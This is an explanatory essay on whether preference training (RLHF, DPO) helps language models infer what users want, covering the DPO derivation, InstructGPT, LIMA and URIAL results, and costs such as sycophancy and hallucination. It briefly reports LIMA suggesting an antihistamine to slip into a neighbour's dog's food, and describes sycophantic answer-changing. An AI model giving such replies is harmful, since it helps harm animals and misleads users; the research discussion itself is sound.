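# Does preference training make language models better at understanding what users want, and what does it cost in reliability?

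## Preference training and what understanding an intention means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train a neural network on a vast body of documents until it estimates well which token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, comes next. The result is a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need further training, and one stage of it is preference training. A person, or nowadays often another AI model, compares replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers adjust the model so that it writes more replies like the chosen one. Preference training is appealing partly because people find it hard to spell out what they want from a reply but much easier to recognise it.

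Researchers disagree about how preference training affects a model's ability to work out what a user wants, and about whether it also makes the model ask too few questions, state more falsehoods or answer less consistently.

The wording of a request may not show what the user wants. Suppose a user pastes a twelve-page contract into a chat window and writes "Can you shorten this?" The user may want a summary to read before a meeting, or a shorter contract that both parties can sign. An excellent reply to one of these requests would be nearly useless for the other, because the parties can't sign a summary, and eight pages of tightened clauses are too long for someone in a hurry.

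### From base model to assistant

Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This example comes from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026). Given the contract, a base model might continue with another clause or the next message of an email thread.

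Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with example replies and train the model to imitate the replies token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. SFT datasets have grown a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mix of 939,104 prompts for an open family of models.

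Preference training comes next. An SFT example gives the model one reply to copy, while a comparison also gives it a reply to avoid and judges each reply as a whole. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to predict how highly a judge would rate a reply, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.

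Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program verifies a mathematical result or runs tests on code. This is not preference training, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is often applied to the same model shortly after preference training.

### From judgements to a training signal

Both methods usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the gap between two scores:

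$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to those of other replies to the same prompt. It does not show that a reply is correct. Lambert points out that the model can learn from the label even when every reply in the comparison is incorrect.

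To fit the reward model, developers take pairs in which a judge preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ and minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. This raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

RLHF then trains the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, on an objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

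$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on replies like those in its training data, and because without it the model may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

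Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about this objective, that its best solution has a closed form. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the model: it equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

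$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The average runs over the preference pairs, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure how much more or less probable each reply is than it was under the reference model. The loss shrinks when the preferred reply, $y_w$, has gained more than the rejected one, $y_l$. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

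In the contract example, suppose that three judges in four prefer the summary to the shorter contract, that these are the only two possible replies, and that the SFT model writes each half of the time. The reward gap is then 1.1. With β at 1, the ideal model writes the summary three times in four, which matches the judges. With β at 0.1, the odds of a summary become $e^{11}$, or about 60,000 to one, so the model almost never writes the shorter contract that a quarter of the judges preferred. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the exact figure means little, but for any β below 1 the ideal model favours the summary more strongly than the judges do. This happens because Bradley–Terry gives each reply only one score and treats disagreement among judges as noise around it. If the judges disagreed because the request has two meanings, the score cannot record that.

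A clarification question ("Do you want a summary or a shorter contract?") is just another possible $y$ in these formulas. Training raises or lowers its probability depending on whether judges prefer it to the alternatives.

### Who judges, and on what evidence

Judges usually see one prompt and a few replies. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface in which a person sees two replies and picks the more helpful and honest one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine replies, which yields six to 36 pairs. In their reinforcement learning, each episode ended after the model received a prompt, wrote one reply and got a reward, so nothing a user might say next could affect the score.

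Preference data includes longer conversations, but according to Lambert, developers normally collect preferences only on responses to the last prompt. The developers of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, deliberately added preference data with several turns.

The judge is also usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to do their best to infer what the user meant, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The training signal therefore reflects a stranger's guess about the user's intention, and some of the most ambiguous requests never reached the model as comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that a labeler's interpretation could differ from what the user intended. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a rate the researchers considered quite high.

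Language models now often make the preference judgements. Lambert describes feedback from AI models as a default method in the research literature. Price explains much of this, since he estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. The preference data for OLMo 2 came from a scaled-up version of UltraFeedback, a pipeline for generating synthetic preferences. But Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a competitive advantage.

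Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI preferences have little noise and more bias. Judging models tend, for instance, to favour replies they wrote themselves. In the contract example, people might split over the two readings, and the raw data would show that disagreement. An AI judge that leans towards summaries would choose the summary consistently, so the data would show no disagreement even if the choice was wrong.

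### Three abilities under one name

"Understanding what the user wants" covers at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

The simplest form of understanding an intention is following explicit instructions. If the user adds "no more than two pages, and keep the clause numbers", the model either complies or does not. Benchmarks such as IFEval use constraints like these because a program can check them. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g.

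Inferring unstated meaning is harder to define. Linguists have studied it for decades as part of pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what language conveys. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the datasets that test it. One of the survey's central terms is implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. When Ann asks "Do you sell paste?" and Bill replies "I sell rubber cement", Ann gathers that he sells no paste. Another is the speech act, an utterance that performs an action. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but it is usually a request. "Can you shorten this?" has the same form, and a model that answered only "Yes" would have made a very basic mistake. The more interesting task is to infer from context which kind of shorter text the user wants. A user who has mentioned a meeting in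 ten minutes probably wants a summary, while one who has complained that the other side refuses to sign anything so long probably wants a shorter contract.

Understanding an intention also includes recognizing when a request is ambiguous, because the clues to what the user wants are sometimes missing or in conflict. A model that recognizes this can ask the user, choose one interpretation and state the assumption, or give a short version for each interpretation.

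These abilities can conflict. A model that is very good at using faint clues may also act on them too readily, while one that treats every request as ambiguous fails to infer what users mean, even if it looks careful. Tests also differ in which of these abilities they can measure. Ma and colleagues note that researchers commonly evaluate language models with multiple-choice questions that ask for the correct interpretation of an utterance. Unless "it is unclear" is among the options, such a test can measure whether a model infers unstated meaning, but not whether it would notice that the meaning is unclear. A model could therefore score higher and still make more wrong guesses in use.

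Papers in this literature don't all use the same terms. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit intentions, and they count staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm as implicit. Nearly every user has those expectations, so meeting them is different from working out which of two documents a particular user needs.

### Clarification, accuracy and consistency

Reliability also needs dividing up, since preference training could improve one part of it and damage another.

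Clarification means asking a question to find out which of several possible meanings the user has in mind. Askell and colleagues count it as part of being helpful, and say the assistant should ask relevant follow-up questions when a task needs more information. They also say it should do the task as concisely and efficiently as possible, which can conflict with asking questions. Whether the model asks when the answer would change its reply, and otherwise proceeds with the task, is therefore a better measure than how many questions it asks.

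Factual accuracy is whether the model's statements are true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a summary that gives a notice period of sixty days when the contract has thirty. Ouyang and colleagues measured something narrower that suits this case well, how often a model makes up information that isn't in the text it was supposed to work from.

Accuracy should be considered together with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Askell and colleagues say an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. One model can be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. A model that is right on 90% of questions but always claims certainty is more accurate than one that is right on 60% and expresses 60% confidence on each, but only the second is well calibrated. The first model's user can't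 tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Consistency means giving equivalent answers when a user rewords or repeats a question, or challenges the answer without new evidence. If "Can you shorten this?" produces a summary of a contract, "Could you make this shorter?" should also produce a summary, not a contract. If the user asks "Are you sure it's thirty days?", the model should keep its answer unless the contract has changed. Changing the answer just because the user questioned it is one form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful.

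Consistency alone proves little about whether a model understands what a user wants, because a model can be consistently wrong, and consistency can be misleading when the request is ambiguous. Language models normally choose words with some randomness, so a model that treats both readings of the contract request as plausible may write a summary on one attempt and a contract on the next. After preference training, it might write a summary every time. It would then score higher on a consistency test, although the request is just as ambiguous.

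### Isolating the effect

Comparing last year's chatbot with this year's, or two companies' products, cannot show whether preference training makes models better at understanding what users want. Commercial models also differ in their pretraining data, size, SFT examples and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, each of which could affect how well a model interprets a request. Outsiders cannot correct for these differences because the developers of leading models do not publish full details. Lambert describes training with many successive rounds, and recipes in which developers train several specialised models and then combine their skills in a final one. Such pipelines may have no single point at which preference training happened.

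Comparing checkpoints of one model can isolate the effect of preference training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, and some developers release one after every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several model families with such public checkpoints, including OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters), OLMo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. An SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint made from it share the same architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning examples, so any difference in their behavior comes from the preference stage.

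*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each stage of its 32-billion-parameter models, which show how much the choice of checkpoints matters. The "Think" version reasons at length before answering, while the "Instruct" version answers directly.

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think: IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 |
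| Instruct: MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 (chat, with an AI judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Instruct: PopQA (short factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Preference training lowered the Think model's instruction-following score by a point and a half, and the reinforcement learning after it raised the score enough to leave the final version ten points above the SFT version. On AlpacaEval, preference training added 27.5 points and reinforcement learning removed about ten. On the factual questions, a rise and a fall nearly cancelled out. Someone who compared only the SFT and final versions would miss the changes on the factual questions and might well credit preference training with the gain in following instructions.

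The opposite error is to blame preference training for an effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Post-training made the models' answers worse at telling the two apart, lowering sensitivity (a measure on which zero is chance) by 0.34 on average. Laubrock had checkpoints from every training stage for two of the models, and in both the change occurred during SFT.

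Comparing checkpoints still leaves several problems. The Olmo 3 base models are not purely predictors of found text, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base training. Some of the SFT examples came from OpenAI's GPT models, which had themselves been through preference training. The SFT checkpoint may therefore already show some of the effects of preference training, in which case the step from SFT to DPO would understate them. The last stage is also mixed, since its rewards depend on both checkable answers and a language-model judge's verdicts on chat replies. Finally, the models are modest in size by commercial standards, at 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the assistants that most people use.

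## The case that preference training teaches models what users want

The optimistic view of preference training starts from the fact that an SFT example gives the model only a reply to copy. If the example pairs the contract request and a remark about a meeting in ten minutes with a good summary, it doesn't show the model that a shorter contract, though equally fluent, would have been useless to this user. The SFT loss also adds up errors token by token, so it may penalize producing the wrong kind of document little more than choosing a few adjectives badly.

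A comparison between the two replies fills that gap. Both are grammatical and on topic, so a judge who prefers the summary is presumably choosing the reply the user wanted. Comparisons can also expose the model's misreadings. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, most of the replies that labelers compared came from the SFT models themselves, so if those models tended to misinterpret some kind of request, the labelers could see the mistake and mark it down. Someone writing an example reply doesn't know which wrong reply the model would otherwise have given.

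The more ambitious part of the argument is that preference training teaches something that generalises across tasks. A reward model has to predict judges' choices on tasks as different as stories, rewrites and factual questions. Surface features won't get it very far, since brevity is good in a summary but often bad in a story. If the winning replies are alike in doing what the user wanted, then estimating what the user wanted is a good way to predict the winner, and a language model trained to score highly has to do something similar. This argument holds only if judges choose replies for that reason and no simpler cue predicts their choices almost as well.

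### InstructGPT

The historical starting point is InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues set out to train GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, to act as its users intended. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model bigger doesn't fix this mismatch.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, chosen with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface for experimenting with models. The labelers wrote the prompts for the first versions, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Besides the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the reward-model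 prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only about 4% asked for a summary.

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. GPT-3 did better with worked examples before each request, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

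These figures include any gains from SFT as well as those from preference training, since GPT-3 had been through neither. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time, which is a better measure of what preference training added. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate preference training, because the later stages also added new prompts and some further training on pretraining text, though the extra text made little difference to labelers' preferences.

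Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model was not just learning the quirks of particular judges. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of other labelers almost as accurately (69.6%) as those of the labelers they had learned from (72.4%).

A win rate doesn't show why labelers liked a reply, so the researchers also asked them more specific questions, including whether the reply failed to follow the correct instruction. InstructGPT failed less often than GPT-3, complied more often with explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, and made up information about half as often when working from a given text. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the model understood users' intentions with the question about the correct instruction, because a well-written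 answer to the wrong request should fail it. But the labelers were guessing what strangers intended, and the comparison with GPT-3 again mixes the effects of SFT and preference training.

It also matters how hard the intentions were to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. This is an impressive improvement, given that over 96% of the training data was in English. But the model only had to recognise that the prompt was an instruction, which is much easier than working out which of two documents someone needs.

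Another example shows the limits of what InstructGPT had learned. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises. A model with a general sense of what users want might have noticed that the question was odd even without such examples.

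The training also took little computation. The final stage for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3. This makes the method easier to adopt, but it leaves open whether the model learned to infer intentions at this stage or mostly learned to use an ability it already had.

### The bounded pragmatic speaker

*Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to connect RLHF with understanding people. It builds on the Rational Speech Act model from cognitive science, in which speakers choose their words by imagining how a listener will interpret them.

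Nguyen treats writing a reply as a communication game. The speaker has an intention $z^*$ and a context $c$, and produces an utterance $u$. The listener infers an intention from the utterance, and the speaker succeeds if that intention is $z^*$. In summarisation, the context is the text to be summarised, the intention is to give a concise and faithful summary, and the speaker succeeds if a reader recognises the result as one.

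With unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the listener, a speaker could check every possible utterance. People and computers can't do this, so Nguyen describes a *bounded* pragmatic speaker with two components. The base speaker proposes plausible utterances, and the theory-of-mind listener estimates how the real listener would interpret them. (Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want.) Together they give

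$$S(u \mid z^*, c) \;\propto\; S_{\mathrm{base}}(u \mid z^*, c)\; L(z^* \mid u, c)$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the base speaker as the prior and the listener as the likelihood.

RLHF leads to a formula of the same shape. For a single prompt, its objective is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

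$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this closed-form solution.

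Nguyen interprets the reference model as the base speaker and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the listener. On this interpretation, RLHF is variational inference on a bounded pragmatic speaker, which means it fits a convenient distribution to one that takes too much computation to use directly. The language model learns to write as if it had consulted the listener, without having to do so each time.

Suppose that, for the user with the meeting in ten minutes, the SFT model would write a shorter contract 80% of the time and a summary 20% of the time. If nine judges in ten prefer the summary, the reward gap is 2.2, and with β at 1 the listener term weights the summary nine times as heavily as the contract. Multiplying by the SFT probabilities gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the summary and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the contract, so the ideal model writes a summary 69% of the time. It behaves like a speaker who usually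 writes contracts but considers how this reader would take one.

But the derivation doesn't depend on why the judges preferred the summary. If nine in ten had chosen it only for its neat headings, every number would be the same. The equivalence would hold even for a reward that counted exclamation marks, because as long as the reward has an upper limit, one can rescale $\exp(r/\beta)$ to lie between zero and one and call it the probability that a listener infers the right intention. Nguyen also shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it serves as both speaker and listener, a case he calls trivial. Because the description fits every language model and practically every reward, it can't be evidence that a particular reward tracks intentions.

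β is also awkward for the interpretation because it is a training setting. Halving it to 0.5 changes the listener's odds from 9:1 to 81:1, and the ideal model then writes a summary 95% of the time. But real readers don't interpret a summary differently because a developer has adjusted β.

Any conclusion about intentions requires a further assumption about the judges. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that RLHF already assumes an underlying human reward function governs the feedback people give. Nguyen's interpretation also requires that function to reflect whether a reply fits the user's intention. Whether it does is an empirical question.

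Nguyen's game also involves a different ability from understanding what a user wants. In the game, the speaker knows the intention from the start, and the listener has to recover it from the reply. When a user asks an assistant "Can you shorten this?", the user knows the intention, and the assistant has to recover it from the request. So even if the interpretation is correct, it shows that RLHF teaches a model to anticipate how people will receive its replies. That skill is useful and perhaps related, but a model could have it and still misread the request.

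A later paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), summarises Nguyen as proposing that RLHF gives models theory-of-mind-like abilities. Nguyen himself is more guarded, calling RLHF a rudimentary way to build such a system. He pictures the real listener as a table with a row for each intention and a column for each utterance. The reward model covers only the row for the target intention, so it can estimate how well a summary fits the request but not what else a reader might take it to be. A score of six out of ten doesn't show whether the summary should be shorter or more faithful. The reward model also predicts only a judge's immediate reaction, and a judge may like a recipe that turns out to be poisonous.

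The framework does suggest a useful experiment. Nguyen describes a procedure, from earlier work he co-wrote, in which a person ranks several of a model's candidate replies. If the person's favourite is much better than the reply the model would have chosen, the model can write good replies but is poor at telling which will suit the listener. If preference training improves this judgement, it should shrink the difference in quality between the person's favourite and the model's choice. Experimenters would need to check that the difference hadn't shrunk merely because the model's replies had become more alike.

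### Training on implied meaning

The equations don't specify what the reward measures, but some researchers have built preference datasets in which the preferred answer is, by design, the correct interpretation of what someone meant.

In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) tuned models on pragmatic preferences and evaluated their open-ended answers. Preference tuning worked better than supervised fine-tuning, and they reported almost no loss in the models' other abilities. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn more when the training data also explains how to infer the meaning from the words.

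The task was to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. If someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and hears "Can birds fly?", the answer is yes. The researchers trained three small models with either SFT or DPO. In one version of the data, the target was only the correct label, and DPO also received the opposite label as the rejected answer. The other version added a line of reasoning before each label. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini generated the reasoning for the correct labels. Because it tended to produce reasoning for the correct label even when given the wrong one, a linguist wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning for the rejected answers.

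The scores below are averages over three test sets of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | SFT, labels only | DPO, labels only | SFT with reasoning | DPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 56.5 | 44.8 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 70.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 69.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 84.2 |

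With labels only, DPO beat SFT in all three models, in line with Wu and colleagues. When there are only two possible answers, knowing that "yes" is correct already tells you that "no" is wrong, so the rejected label adds no information. DPO must therefore have done better for a reason other than the one the optimistic view proposes. One possible reason is the learning rate, which was the same for both methods and is low for SFT. Llama got worse after SFT on labels, which suggests that SFT was a weak baseline.

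The rejected answers carry extra information only when they include reasoning, because then they show how someone might misunderstand. Yet with reasoning included, SFT clearly beat DPO in Gemma, beat it very slightly in Llama, and lost to it in Qwen. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model may have limited its improvement, and that DPO tends to teach models to avoid the rejected text more than to produce the preferred text. The templates may also have contributed, since a model can learn to tell 50 stock passages from gpt-4o-mini's prose without learning anything about implied meaning.

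Adding reasoning raised scores by a reported average of 11.12 points, but the effect ranged from a gain of 37.5 points for SFT on Llama to a loss of 4.3 for DPO on Gemma. Sravanthi and colleagues also tested Gemma on tasks absent from the training data, where training with reasoning scored an average of 16.10 points higher than training on labels. Much of that gain came from working out what words such as "this" and "there" refer to, a task on which SFT on labels had lowered the score from 15.8 to 4.3. On three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, with many sentences using figurative language, DPO with reasoning scored 58.8, compared with 59.0 for the untrained model.

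In another experiment relevant to Nguyen's argument, the researchers swapped the correct and incorrect reasoning so that DPO rewarded misunderstanding. Performance fell by 25 to 30% across the question-answering tasks. Preference training can therefore make a model better or worse at interpreting people, depending on what it rewards.

Annotators or designers decided the correct interpretations in these datasets in advance, so the datasets are good evidence that preference training *can* teach a model to infer unstated meaning, but much weaker evidence that ordinary preference data does so. However, *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) reports that both SFT and DPO improve the pragmatic competence of base models.

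### Putting the intention into the reward

If ordinary preferences are an unreliable guide to intentions, developers could represent the intentions explicitly. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization, an extension of DPO.

They object that DPO uses a single scoring function for everyone, which tends to favour the majority when people disagree. They also object that DPO only compares replies, so a model can satisfy every comparison even when both replies miss what the user wanted, and that it has no particular defence against prompts designed to mislead the model. One of their examples is the question "Which drink most-likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease?" They say DPO can't infer the cultural context and gives the answer that suits the majority, presumably alcohol.

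A-IPO adds an intention module. A language model first splits the prompt into sub-questions. The system retrieves relevant material from Wikipedia, discards statements that fail a fact-check, and passes the rest to the module, which estimates the probability of each intention on a fixed list. The module learns this from prompts with labels showing which intentions are present. The reward then includes a bonus for replies that match the inferred intention $I$:

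$$r'(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(y, I)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity between the reply and the intention, and λ sets the size of the bonus. In the Bradley–Terry model, the bonus adds $\lambda(\mathrm{sim}(y_w, I) - \mathrm{sim}(y_l, I))$ to the log-odds that the preferred reply wins. If this term equals 1, a preferred reply that had a 50% chance of winning now has a 73% chance. If the module has inferred that the user wants something to read before a meeting, the summary gets the larger bonus, even if the judges were split.

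Wang and colleagues present the larger margin between preferred and rejected replies as a theoretical advantage over DPO, but part of that margin is simply an added similarity bonus. The two replies in a training pair are fixed texts, so if the similarity depends only on the text and the inferred intention, the bonus stays the same however the language model changes. Because the bonus is a separate term in their final loss, it can't push the language model directly towards better replies. Any improvement probably comes from giving the language model the inferred intention as an additional input.

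The reported gains are large, up to 24.8 points in win rate and 45.6 points in "response-intention consistency" on a benchmark called REAL-PREF. Both figures are the best results among the comparisons, and the researchers built the benchmark themselves. The consistency measure is also close to what the bonus rewards, so the win rate is probably the better guide to whether replies improved.

A-IPO can also produce confident but wrong inferences about what someone wants. In the liver example, the model would have to infer Ali Khalid's habits from his name, and the inference could easily be wrong. The similarity bonus favours replies that fit the inference, so a reply asking whether he drinks alcohol would benefit from it only if the module had listed asking as a possible intention.

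## The case that understanding comes from pretraining

A base model may already infer what people mean, in which case later training mainly gets it to act on the inference. This is plausible because pretraining text is full of people responding to one another. Someone asks a vague question on a forum and a stranger works out what they meant, or a character in a novel takes a hint. To predict such replies well, a model has to pick up on what the first speaker wanted, or at least on cues that go with it. On this view, a base model continues the contract with another clause because nothing in the prompt marks the document as a conversation with an assistant, not because it has misunderstood the user.

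This would also explain why the last stage of InstructGPT's training could change the model's behaviour so much with so little computation.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the view its best-known form, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that "alignment", the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

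Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the assistants were built on different base models. An experiment on conversation gives stronger evidence. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, which the researchers graded themselves, but 30 dialogues seem too few to teach a model to follow a conversation from scratch.

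LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but was more likely to give an unsafe reply when the malicious intent was implicit. One user, fed up with a neighbour's barking dog, asked what to slip into the dog's food that would look natural, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the user's intent or detected it but had never learned to respond accordingly. The second explanation is plausible because only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests.

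### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7b-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF, always taking the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's reply so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

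The base model ranked the token chosen by the tuned model first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the tokens it ranked lower were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while words that carried the facts of an answer mostly ranked first. The two models differed most near the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other pairs of models, but the tuned models in those pairs had been trained only with SFT, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

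The high agreement between the models is good evidence that the base model can write a suitable reply, but not that it would have inferred what the user wanted. Suppose the chat model answers the contract request with "Here is a summary". The base model is then continuing a text that already introduces a summary, so its predictions will match most of what follows, even if it would never have begun a summary itself. In a reply of 250 tokens, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and a single one can determine whether the reply is a summary or a shorter contract. That choice usually comes near the start, where the models differ most.

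### How far a prompt can go

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a base model could work as an assistant without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's request. The text contains general instructions for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example exchanges in a friendly, well-organised style. OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety.

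| Llama 2 model and measure | Base model, simple template | Base model with URIAL | Chat model (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: helpfulness | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| 7B: safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| 7B: average of all six | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 70B: helpfulness | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 70B: safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| 70B: average of all six | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap in average score between the smaller base model and its chat version. With the prompt, the larger base model scored slightly higher on average than its chat version, and both base models scored higher than their chat versions on helpfulness.

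This is a striking result for three examples, but it isn't clear how much of it reflects understanding. Plain examples, without the friendly style or the instructions, raised the smaller model's average only from 2.90 to 3.18, and the replies were less than half as long as with URIAL. The graders may just have liked the style. Lin and colleagues partly modelled their examples on the lists ChatGPT tends to write, a habit they attribute to human feedback, so the prompt probably passed on some of what ChatGPT had gained from preference training. Many requests, such as one for common types of renewable energy, also left little to infer.

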